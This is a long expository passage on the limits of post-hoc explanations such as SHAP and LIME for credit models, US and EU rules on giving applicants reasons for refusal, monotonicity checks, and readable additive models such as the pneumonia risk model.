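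Their definition is more useful for compliance because a behavioural requirement concerns what happens when an input changes. In the last row, changing the first input to 0 raises the output from 1 to 1.5, even though that input's SHAP value is zero. A lender could not cite that value as evidence that the output stays the same when the input changes.

A nonzero value can be more informative, depending on the version of SHAP. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the interventional version, which draws unknown inputs without regard to the known ones, always gives zero to an input that the model ignores. An exact nonzero value therefore proves that the model uses the input. The observational version accounts for correlations, so it can give a nonzero value to an input that the model ignores, such as age in a model that uses only years of credit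 history.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the misleading values to the averages that SHAP puts into Shapley's formula, not to the formula itself. One replacement they developed for these averages gives a set of facts the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the corrected scores are 1 for the first input and 0 for the second.

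In 2026, they compared these corrected scores with ordinary SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring how well the two lists of most important inputs matched on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The average ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers. They interpret the results as showing essentially no correlation, which seems too strong given an average as high as 0.84. Corrected scores still describe one case at a time, so they cannot establish monotonicity either.

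### Disagreement between explanations

Two correct methods can give very different explanations of the same output. Herbinger and colleagues trace this to how each method handles correlated inputs and interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another.

The example model has an interaction above 90% credit use. For an applicant in that range with two or more missed payments, the missed payments contribute 15.3 points when counted before credit use and 2.5 when counted after it. SHAP reports the average, 8.9. All three numbers are correct, and the wide gap between them suggests that the model behaves unusually in this part of the domain. For the applicant with one missed payment, the contributions are 6.1 and 7.5, in the same order.

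Smaller choices, such as how inputs are binned, can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* finds that sorting inputs into three bins typically shifted SHAP values by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking even though the predictions did not change. With five or more bins, the shifts in LIME were no larger than the differences between two runs on the same data. The inputs at the top of the ranking stayed the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, finds that all of them rely on assumptions and recommends that anyone reporting an attribution state which averages and reference cases it uses.

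Explanations also vary between models that make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between such models across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of them, the two models differed in at least one of their three most important inputs according to SHAP, and in 8% they shared none of the three. Repeating SHAP on the same model gave identical values, so the differences came from the models. A lender could therefore switch models and give a different explanation for the same refusal.

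Explanations sometimes agree. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined groups of models with similar accuracy, including 27 that predict wine quality. LIME ranked the same input first for nearly all of them in every test case. Overall, LIME and SHAP usually identified the most important inputs correctly but were less reliable about the direction in which the output would move, which a monotonicity test depends on.

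### Deliberate manipulation

A dishonest firm can manipulate these explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) introduced the best-known attack. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered copies of real cases, and many of the copies look unlike any real person. The attacker adds a component that recognises such copies and sends them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model scores real applicants. The explanations then mostly describe the harmless model.

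The attack worked on data from criminal justice and credit scoring, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the criminal-justice experiment and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detected the hidden bias substantially better. These combinations make the original attack harder but do not guarantee that a new one would fail.

If the discriminatory model uses race as an input, a reviewer with the full list of inputs can see that without any explanation. The attack is more dangerous when a firm provides only the explanations, or lets an outside reviewer run the model without inspecting it.

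### Explanations that carry proofs

An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Removing any fact from the set would break the guarantee.

In the example model, the approved applicant has two missed payments and 95% credit use. Nobody with two or more missed payments gets more than 40 points, and the lender refuses only at 42 or more. The abductive explanation for the approval is therefore that the applicant has two or more missed payments. This explanation is provably correct, but it is absurd for missed payments to guarantee approval. If the lender also knows that it refused someone with 95% credit use and one missed payment, it has proof that its decisions are not monotone.

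The explanation for a different applicant might reveal nothing. For someone with no missed payments and 30% credit use, either fact alone guarantees approval, and both look like good reasons.

An abductive explanation holds for every applicant who shares the stated facts, so it can prove that a model meets some behavioural requirements. For example, if a rule required the lender to approve everyone with no missed payments, the explanation "no missed payments" for an approval would prove compliance. Monotonicity is harder to prove because it involves comparing applicants with different numbers of missed payments, while each abductive explanation either fixes that number or leaves it out.

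Finding these explanations can take a lot of computation, because the guarantee has to hold for every combination of the remaining inputs. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives a faster method for classifiers that are monotone in every input. If the decision is the same with all the free inputs at their lowest values as with all of them at their highest, monotonicity ensures that it is the same everywhere in between. The algorithm frees one input at a time, runs the model at the two extremes, and fixes the input again if the decisions differ, so it needs only two runs per input.

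Their example is a student with 10 out of 10 for a quiz and an exam, 5 for homework and 0 for an optional project. The final score is the higher of the project mark and a weighted sum of the other three, with weights of 0.3 for the quiz, 0.6 for the exam and 0.1 for homework. The student scores 9.5 and gets an A, which requires at least 9. Lowering the quiz mark to 0 reduces the grade to a C, and lowering the exam mark to 0 reduces it to an E, so the algorithm keeps both. The homework and project marks can take any value without changing the grade. After eight runs, the explanation is that the student got full marks in the quiz and the exam.

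The shortcut fails if the model is not monotone. Suppose the lender applies it to an applicant with no missed payments and 95% credit use, who gets 35 points and a loan. The algorithm first frees missed payments. The totals at the extremes are 35 and 40, both approvals, so it drops that input. It then frees credit use as well. The totals at the extremes are now 10 and 40, again both approvals, so it drops that input too. The result implies that the lender approves everyone, but the lender refuses applicants with one missed payment and credit use above 90%. A lender therefore has to establish monotonicity by other means before using this method.

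Computing exact SHAP values is practical for tree ensembles but very slow for most neural networks, because the number of sets of inputs doubles with each input added. Software usually estimates the values from a sample of these sets. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates limits within which the exact value is proven to lie.

Their algorithm starts with all the sets of inputs in one group and uses techniques from neural network verification to bound how much an input could contribute within the group. It then splits the group by whether the sets include some other input, calculates new bounds for each part, and repeats this until the bounds are tight enough. For a dataset with 25 inputs, it typically found the exact values in 316 seconds. With 60 inputs, it took 13 seconds to narrow the bounds to within 10% of the network's output, but it could not reach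 1%. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 inputs, it found no tight bounds.

This removes the error that comes from poor estimates. But the values in the table for the example model are already exact, and the value for missed payments still rises as the risk points fall. Proving that this value is 8.91 would not reveal that the total dropped from 45 to 40. Even a complete set of exact SHAP values would add little, because a reviewer who summed them for each applicant would recover the model's outputs, which can be compared directly without SHAP.

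### Using explanations to find faults

These limits matter less when looking for faults in a model than when certifying that it has none, because someone debugging a model can test a misleading explanation and discard it. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem in exploring data or debugging code, and object mainly to relying on them in legal or safety-critical settings.

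In the example, a validator could begin with the SHAP values of credit use. Two applicants with 95% credit use have values of 19.54 and 12.41, so the effect of credit use must depend on missed payments. The validator could then draw individual plots for applicants in that band and find the drop at once. In a model with hundreds of inputs, such a clue could save a lot of searching. But it can also mislead, because SHAP may give the lowest rank to the input that a rule concerns, as it did for groundwater in Kumar's earthquake model.

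The evidence that explanations help people make better decisions is weaker. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested explanations based on Shapley values in 3,735 instances where analysts worked with an AI system. The explanations made the analysts more confident but did not improve their performance. The analysts were not searching a model for violations, so the result may not apply to validators. Still, it gives a bank good reason to record which tests its validators ran after reading an explanation, and the results, rather than how convincing they found the explanation.

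## Giving reasons to people who are refused

A lender that refuses credit must explain the decision to the applicant, and no proof about the model can replace that explanation. A proof of monotonicity covers every possible applicant but does not explain why the lender refused a particular one. The lender still has to decide which reasons are accurate, and for a complex model it usually relies on post-hoc methods such as SHAP.

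### What US lenders must tell applicants

Section 1002.9 of Regulation B (CFPB, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*) gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, its adverse action notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and can't simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant fell short of the passing score.

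The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if it would puzzle the applicant. The CFPB does not require a fixed number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". For the refused applicant in the example, who has one missed payment and 95% credit use, the lender could write just "credit use" and "missed payments", without saying whether either should be higher or lower.

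The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders that rely on a credit report to disclose any credit score they used and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, which may not be what led to the refusal. Suppose a credit bureau lowered an applicant's score for opening several accounts, but the lender refused because the applicant's income was too low for the loan. The lender should tell the applicant both reasons, and the CFPB warns that listing the key factors does not satisfy Regulation B.

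The CFPB used to give more specific advice about complex models in two circulars. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy analysis by the US nonprofit FinRegLab, describes both. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB told lenders to validate whatever method they use to find reasons, and cautioned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. In Circular 2023-03, it warned against vague reasons. For example, a lender that predicts income from an applicant's education probably could not give only "insufficient projected income" as its reason.

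The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The regulation and its official interpretation still apply. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which advises consumers' lawyers, says the withdrawal notice did not criticise any particular document. The CFPB did not change section 1002.9 when it amended Regulation B in April 2026. US lenders therefore still have to give accurate reasons, but FinRegLab points out that the law sets no measure or threshold for accuracy.

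### Choosing the principal reasons

Under the official interpretation, a lender using a credit scoring system can select reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

Finding the main reason for a refusal takes only subtraction on a scorecard, because each factor has its own points. It is harder in the example model because the points from tree B depend on both inputs together, but SHAP can divide those points between the inputs. With all applicants as the baseline, the refused applicant's SHAP values are 19.54 for credit use and 6.79 for missed payments, so credit use is the leading reason.

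To compare the applicant with people who only just passed, a lender can use baseline Shapley, a version of SHAP with one reference person. Take an approved applicant with two missed payments and 70% credit use, who has 40 points. Changing the missed payments to one lowers the total to 30, and then changing credit use to 95% raises it to 45. In the other order, changing credit use leaves the total at 40, and changing missed payments raises it to 45. The average contributions are

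missed payments: (−10 + 5) ÷ 2 = −2.5

credit use: (15 + 0) ÷ 2 = 7.5.

Averaging such results over everyone in a comparison group gives:

| Comparison group | Credit use | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 19.54 | 6.79 |
| Approved applicants with 40 points | 6.56 | −1.56 |
| Approved applicants with 35 or 40 points | 3.50 | 3.83 |

Everyone with 40 points has missed more payments than the refused applicant, so a lender using that group would give credit use as the only reason. If the lender also included the people with 35 points, who have never missed a payment, missed payments would become the main reason. Either group could reasonably count as "at or slightly above the minimum passing score".

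Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found in simulated credit records that the leading reason for a lower score can change with the comparison group. One applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available revolving credit. The delinquency was the leading reason when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. The leading reason became revolving credit use when the comparison was limited to people who had narrowly passed with more similar delinquency histories, who used 27% of their available revolving credit on average. A lender should therefore choose its comparison group before looking at individual cases, or it could pick the group that gives the most convenient reason.

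*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference person close to the passing score, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. That seems sensible, but the interpretation also accepts the average of all applicants as the reference.

They also show that Shapley values can leave the most useful reason out of a notice. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score (measured in log-odds), but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the credit-use figure was an error in the credit report, correcting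 it alone would lower the score by 4, but the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when at least one of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes the penalty to neither factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of ranking method depends on the purpose of the notice, and the regulation does not settle which method to use.

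### How monotonicity makes a reason safer to act on

The faulty model refuses the example applicant, who has one missed payment, but would approve them with none (35 points) or two (40 points). "Missed payments" is therefore a true reason for the refusal, but the applicant will probably take it to mean that fewer are better. They could get the loan sooner by missing another payment than by waiting for the first to drop off their record.

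Making the model monotone removes this absurdity. Once the lender repairs tree B by raising its final value to 15, a second missed payment leaves the total at 45 points. More generally, suppose a monotone model refuses someone with *m* missed payments and credit use *u*. Then for every *m*′ ≥ *m*,

*f*(*m*′, *u*) ≥ *f*(*m*, *u*) ≥ 42,

so missing more payments can never turn the refusal into an approval. If a change in missed payments alone would get the loan, it has to be a reduction, and any larger reduction would work as well.

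The repair hardly changes the explanation. The SHAP values become about 19.8 for credit use and 6.5 for missed payments, so a lender using all applicants as the comparison group would send the same two reasons in the same order. Nobody could tell from the notice whether the faulty or repaired model had refused the loan. With the repaired model, however, applicants cannot improve their result by acting on the notice in the wrong direction.

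### Taking reasons from a second model

One proposed shortcut is to score applicants with a complex model and take the reasons from a simpler one, called a proxy model. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues, 2021) compared a monotone neural network with a logistic regression that used the same 30 inputs. All the authors worked for the credit bureau Equifax, which had a commercial interest in the result because the network was its own product, NeuroDecision.

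The two models often gave the same person different scores and reasons. Among consumers the network scored at 400, the proxy's scores ranged from 348 to 563. For 95% of consumers, the top reasons differed in content or order. For one consumer, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection, while the proxy's was credit card use. Card use was not among the network's four main reasons, so this consumer could have paid down their cards without much effect on the network's score.

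The 95% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it includes lists that differ only in order, which the official interpretation does not specify. Some of the mismatched reasons were also nearly the same, such as the number of 30-day delinquencies and the number of accounts 30 days delinquent, and a lender might well describe both in the same words. McBurnett and colleagues also appear to have trained the proxy to predict defaults, not to imitate the network, and a closer imitation might have agreed with the network more often. Their legal objection to proxies is still a good one, because a lender must describe the factors it actually scored.

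They also compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained network and found that 99.79% of the reasons differed. This is weaker evidence, since two models that score people differently should give different reasons. Their plots are more persuasive. In one, the unconstrained network raised a consumer's credit score as the amount past due increased. A notice that gave the amount past due as a reason for refusal would have been accurate, but paying off the debt could have lowered the score.

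McBurnett and colleagues conclude that a consumer who acts on the reasons from a suitably constrained model will always improve their score. Monotonicity cannot guarantee this, because the improvement may be zero or too small to change the decision.

### Testing whether the reasons are accurate

The law sets no threshold for accuracy, so lenders have to devise their own tests. FinRegLab worked with two Stanford academics to test tools from seven companies on applicants whom credit models would have refused. The project's funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth.

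In the first test, the researchers altered the inputs that a tool had identified as most important and checked whether the prediction changed more than when they altered random or closely correlated inputs. In the second, they looked for other people with similar values for those important inputs and checked whether the model gave them similar predictions. They also compared the four inputs that different tools ranked highest for the same person.

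Some tools passed the first two tests and others did not, and they differed most on complex models. Many of the tools that used SHAP did well, but some did badly, so using SHAP does not guarantee an accurate notice. The better tools also agreed with one another more often, especially once the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, if three tools name three slightly different measures of late payment, a lender can report all of them as late payments.

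Grouping loses detail that an applicant may need. FinRegLab gives the example of a model in which late mortgage payments raise the predicted risk much more when the balance is large. If the notice lists late payments and the mortgage balance as separate reasons, the applicant cannot see that the combination caused the refusal.

These tests would not find the fault in the example model. Credit use and missed payments both strongly affect the refused applicant's total, so a tool that named them would do well on the first test. That test measures only how much the prediction changes, not whether it changes in the right direction.

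### Whether acting on a reason would change the decision

Applicants may reasonably expect the reasons in a notice to tell them how to get a loan next time. Researchers use the term recourse for a person's ability to gain approval by changing their inputs. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) score each input by the share of the changes a person could make to it that would lead to approval. Age, for instance, always scores zero because applicants can't change it. If changing one input necessarily changes another, they include that effect too.

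In one example, a model refuses an applicant who has three existing loans and no guarantor. It would approve the application with two loans or none, but would still refuse it with one. The number of loans therefore has a responsiveness score of 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that input scores 1.

They then trained models on three public lending datasets and took the four inputs with the highest SHAP values as the reasons for each refusal. One model was a logistic regression trained on data about home-equity credit. Of the people it refused:

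- 41.0% could get approval by changing one input
- 36.8% would have to change two or more together
- 22.2% could not get approval through any feasible change

For 77.3% of the people refused, none of SHAP's four reasons was an input whose change alone could win approval. This figure overstates SHAP's failures, because 59% of the people had no such input. Among those who did, SHAP's reasons included at least one for about 55%. Logistic regression is already monotone in each input, so a monotonicity constraint would not have helped the rest.

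Monotonicity would have helped with some of the other refusals that Cheon and colleagues found. One tree ensemble refused an applicant with 99% credit use. It would have approved the same person at 66%, but not at 55%. For another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581.

A responsiveness score can hide this kind of fault. In the example model, the refused applicant would get the loan with either no missed payments or two, so missed payments have the highest possible score of 1. Credit use scores only about 0.9 if every level from 0% to 100% is equally likely, because levels above 90% still lead to refusal. The method would therefore rank missed payments first, partly because of the fault. If past missed payments can't be undone, the only change left is to miss more, and the score is still 1, whereas in the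 repaired model it would be 0. Cheon and colleagues suggest a stricter score that counts only inputs whose effect is consistent and in the direction people expect, which would exclude missed payments.

A US lender could not list the most responsive inputs in place of its principal reasons. Cheon and colleagues propose withholding explanations from people who have no way to change the decision, and alerting the model's developers or a regulator instead, because they worry that a list of reasons would give these people false hope. But section 1002.9 entitles these people, too, to the actual reasons. For example, a recent bankruptcy may be the main reason for a refusal, and FinRegLab notes that it stays on a credit report for seven to ten years. The lender would still have to disclose it, and could separately tell the applicant what would help.

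That advice may involve many changes. FinRegLab asked the companies in its study to recommend changes, preferably no more than four, that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. The companies recommended about eight on average, even for the relatively simple models. The number might have been smaller for applicants who were only narrowly refused. The lender may also have changed its model by the time an applicant has followed the advice.

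### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

European law instead lets people subject to certain automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, which began with a mobile phone contract.

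An automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria led an operator in Austria to refuse a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts, CK objected that her credit score was good and wanted to know how the company had reached its assessment.

The court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen reports. The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. If it calls this information a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests, according to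 the CDBF's Swiss commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

A list such as "credit use, missed payments" would probably fall short of this standard, because it does not explain how the lender used either fact. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU suggested that a company might meet the standard by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the applicant with 45 points, a full answer would be that the total would have been 30 with credit use between 50% and 90%, 35 with no missed payments, and 40 with two. The last figure would reveal the fault to the applicant. A US lender could lawfully leave it out, and a European lender might leave it out too, because the court did not require companies to list every possible variation.

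Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk system. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. People can use it for credit assessments and for life and health insurance prices, but not for systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Since the GDPR right concerns automated decisions, a patient whose doctor makes the final decision with the help of such a device may have neither right.

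## Using a model that can be read directly

A lender can avoid many problems with post-hoc explanations by using a model simple enough to read. If the model also has the right form, a reviewer can prove some behavioural requirements just by looking at its curves.

### Scorecards and additive models

A scorecard gives points for each fact and adds them up. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-line example that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. Three lines on past arrests are worth a point each, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A score of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, and a score of 4 means 95.3%. An algorithm chose the lines and their points from data.

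An additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input:

*f*(*x*) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ),

where *b* is a constant. If the output is a probability, the model converts the total with a fixed function that always rises, so a higher total always means a higher probability.

Additive models differ mainly in how they build the curve for each input. The classic version uses splines, which are smooth curves made by joining polynomial pieces. An explainable boosting machine builds each curve from many small decision trees, so the curve has steps. A neural additive model trains a separate neural network for each input. If a model also has terms for pairs of inputs, a reviewer can view each pair term as a heat map.

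### When reading a curve is a proof

Suppose an additive model has no pair terms, and one applicant's first input rises from *a* to *a*′ while the others, *z*, stay fixed. The other curves cancel:

*f*(*a*′, *z*) − *f*(*a*, *z*) = *f*₁(*a*′) − *f*₁(*a*).

The change is the same for every *z*, so if the curve never falls, the model is monotone in that input for every possible applicant. If the curve falls anywhere, the fault affects everyone at that level, which makes it easier to detect than the fault in the example model, which occurs only for a rare combination of inputs.

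Some other properties are almost as easy to check. A flat curve proves invariance. For weak pairwise monotonicity, a reviewer can check that one curve is at least as steep as the other at every value. For a limit on the output, the reviewer can add up the highest points of all the curves to get the highest possible total. But if two inputs are linked, as balance and credit use are, the reviewer has to add the changes in both curves.

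### How a pair term breaks the proof

The example model can be written as two curves and a pair term:

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 for none, 20 for one, 30 for two or more |
| Credit use | 0 up to 50%, 10 from there to 90%, 25 above 90% |
| Pair term | −15 for two or more missed payments with credit use above 90%, otherwise 0 |

Both curves rise at every step, so a reviewer who read only the curves would pass the model. But above 90% credit use, the pair term subtracts 15 points, more than the 10 that the curve adds for a second missed payment.

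Without the pair term, the model is a monotone scorecard. Only the faulty total changes, rising from 40 to 55. The lender would then refuse another 0.5% of applicants, who are the riskiest under the default rates assumed earlier.

Several pair terms can together cause a fault that none of them would cause alone. Suppose the curve adds 10 points for a second missed payment, and three pair terms each subtract 4: one for high earners, one for homeowners and one for people with long credit histories. Each reduction is smaller than 10, so each heat map looks harmless beside the curve. But for a high-earning homeowner with a long credit history, the reductions total 12 points, so a second missed payment lowers the score by 2.

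A computer can check this quickly. For each step in an input, it adds the rise in the curve to the lowest change in each pair term that contains the input. If the inputs can vary freely, the model is monotone in that input exactly when none of these sums is negative. With ten inputs at ten levels each and every possible pair term, the computer can check one input using 810 differences from the heat maps instead of a billion individual plots.

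### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case for readable models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a program that generated readable rules produced one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

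The pattern was real. It arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was successful. The patients also tended to seek help sooner, according to slides by Caruana (2017). If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home the people who needed intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained. They chose logistic regression instead, because they could change its weight for asthma by hand.

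Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model with 46 curves and 10 pair terms on data from the project. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a common type of tree ensemble. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s rules had not revealed the chest pain pattern, according to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

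Someone editing this model can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They can conclude that the original term is unsafe for deciding whom to admit, but not that asthma protects people from pneumonia. They also can't read the correct value from the data, because most of the asthmatic patients in it received intensive care. Withholding that care to collect better data would be unethical, so a clinician has to judge how much risk to add.

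Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining may not solve the problem either. Caruana and colleagues warn that this can change the remaining curves, so the model could attribute some of asthma's apparent benefit to a related input such as chronic lung disease. In later slides, Caruana (2022) considers the unedited model suitable for health insurers, who only need a forecast.

Other parts of the model also had to be read with care. The data coded normal heart rates as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, but the model's curve still covered that range. Predicted risk fell after age 100, probably because so few patients were that old. The pair term for age and cancer fell with age among cancer patients, while the main age curve mostly rose, so a reader has to add the two to see how predicted risk changes with age for those patients.

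### Readable curves that broke monotonicity

*Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* reports similar faults in four fields. The researchers trained a neural additive model on each dataset, compared its curves with what they expected, and trained a second version with penalties for breaking monotonicity.

| Field | People in the data | Fault in the first model | Error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
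| Criminology | 7,214 defendants | Juvenile misdemeanours raised predicted reoffending more than juvenile felonies | 34.0%, 33.4% |
| Education | 18,692 law students | Better first-year law grades could lower the predicted chance of passing the bar exam | 8.9%, 8.8% |
| Health care | 470 lung cancer patients | Coughing raised the predicted risk of death more than coughing up blood | 20.5%, 20.5% |
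| Finance | Applicants for home-equity credit | A worse recent delinquency could lower predicted risk | 27.3%, 27.0% |

In the health care model, each curve the researchers checked went in the right direction when viewed alone. They found the fault only when they compared the curve for coughing with the one for coughing up blood, so reviewers should plot related curves on the same scale.

The researchers suggest that such faults arise because few people have many past offences or late payments, and because each additional one tends to matter less. They tested this by simulating 10,000 cases at a time from a curve that always rises. The average outcomes were out of order in 1.8% of runs with the steepest curve and 21.6% with the flattest. In a simulation with two inputs, the averages violated pairwise monotonicity in 69.2% of runs.

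Correcting the curves didn't reduce accuracy, but it didn't necessarily make a model useful. Of the 117 lung cancer patients in the test data, 16 died within a year of surgery, and neither version of the additive model predicted any of those deaths.

### How many terms a person can check

Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. That is too many to study carefully, so they ranked the terms by their effect on each patient's risk and discussed the top six for three patients. This is a sensible way to explain a prediction, but it can't prove monotonicity, because a low-ranked term may violate it. In the law school model, first-year grades had so little effect that the reversal hardly changed the model's accuracy, but it could still count against students who had done well.

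Rudin notes that people can keep only seven things in mind at once, give or take two. That limit matters less for a model without pair terms, because a patient reviewer could check even 46 curves by taking them one at a time and recording each result.

Pair terms make a model much harder to review because the reviewer has to combine them. By default, the usual software for explainable boosting machines allows five pair terms per input, so a model with 13 inputs could have 65, each shown as a heat map. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these maps are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge, and proposes limiting each one to a single smooth hill or valley. These shapes are easier to read, but a hill that peaks inside the input domain rises and then falls, which can break monotonicity. Koike leaves monotone shapes to future work.

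Even a single curve is safer to check by computer than by eye. In the criminology study, the curve for juvenile felonies fell slightly after the first charge, which the researchers noticed only on closer inspection. A program can compare every pair of neighbouring steps and find a drop too small to see on a plot. Kumar also used a solver to check readable models.

### Which models a computer can explain quickly

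In a series of papers, Shahaf Bassan and others measure interpretability by how quickly an algorithm can find an explanation. One of their main examples of an explanation is the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision, a version of the abductive explanation described earlier. Below, "hard" means no known method is fast in every case.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that finding the smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine one decision is easy in a linear model but hard in a decision tree. The reverse is true for finding the smallest set that is enough for every decision.

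Combining models usually makes them harder to explain. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, prove that explanations are hard to compute for ensembles of many tiny trees, and even for two linear models combined. But several kinds of explanation are easy to compute when there are only a few trees, so the two-tree example model is a much better candidate than an ensemble of hundreds.

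For additive models without pair terms, the difficulty of finding a set of inputs that guarantees the decision depends on whether the inputs are discrete or continuous. If each input has a short list of possible values, an algorithm can find the highest and lowest points of every curve, then fix the inputs that could move the total furthest towards the opposite decision until the rest can no longer change the outcome. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that this is fast. With continuous inputs, the paper classifies the task as still fast for splines but hard for neural additive models and explainable boosting machines. Sorting continuous inputs into bins, as many modellers already do, avoids this difficulty.

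It can still be hard to tell whether an input ever affects a decision. Suppose the lender adds an input worth 1 point to the scorecard above. Without it, every total is a multiple of 5, and the lender refuses at 42, so the extra point can raise an approved total to 41 at most and never changes a decision. With dozens of inputs worth uneven numbers of points, someone would have to check whether any combination of the others adds up to exactly 41. This search is unnecessary if the input's curve is flat, because the input then has no effect at all.

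These results describe the work a computer must do in the worst case, but a person may still find a small decision tree easier to read than a linear model.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin argues that people should stop using black boxes, meaning models that are too complicated or too secret to read, for high-stakes decisions. The argument has four main premises:

1. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones.
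2. A post-hoc explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the model.
3. Black boxes are harder to correct and to combine with facts outside the data.
4. When the stakes are high, a flawed model costs more than the extra work of building a readable one.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 facts about a person. If each fact has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. A model with three short rules was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. One of its rules predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20. A US lender could not use a rule like that because Regulation B bans sex as an input, and anyone reading the model would notice immediately that it uses sex.

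Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require firms that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

The second premise is a good reason not to treat explanations as proof, but it doesn't rule out proving a property of a complicated model without a post-hoc explanation. A lender that only needs to show monotonicity could prove it this way and keep the complicated model.

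The first premise is the most disputed. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared newer additive models with black boxes. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call those results strong evidence that readable models need not be less accurate. They also tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that explainable boosting machines were among the best at predicting quantities, while no method was consistently best at classification. They did not test black boxes, so their results can't show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model.

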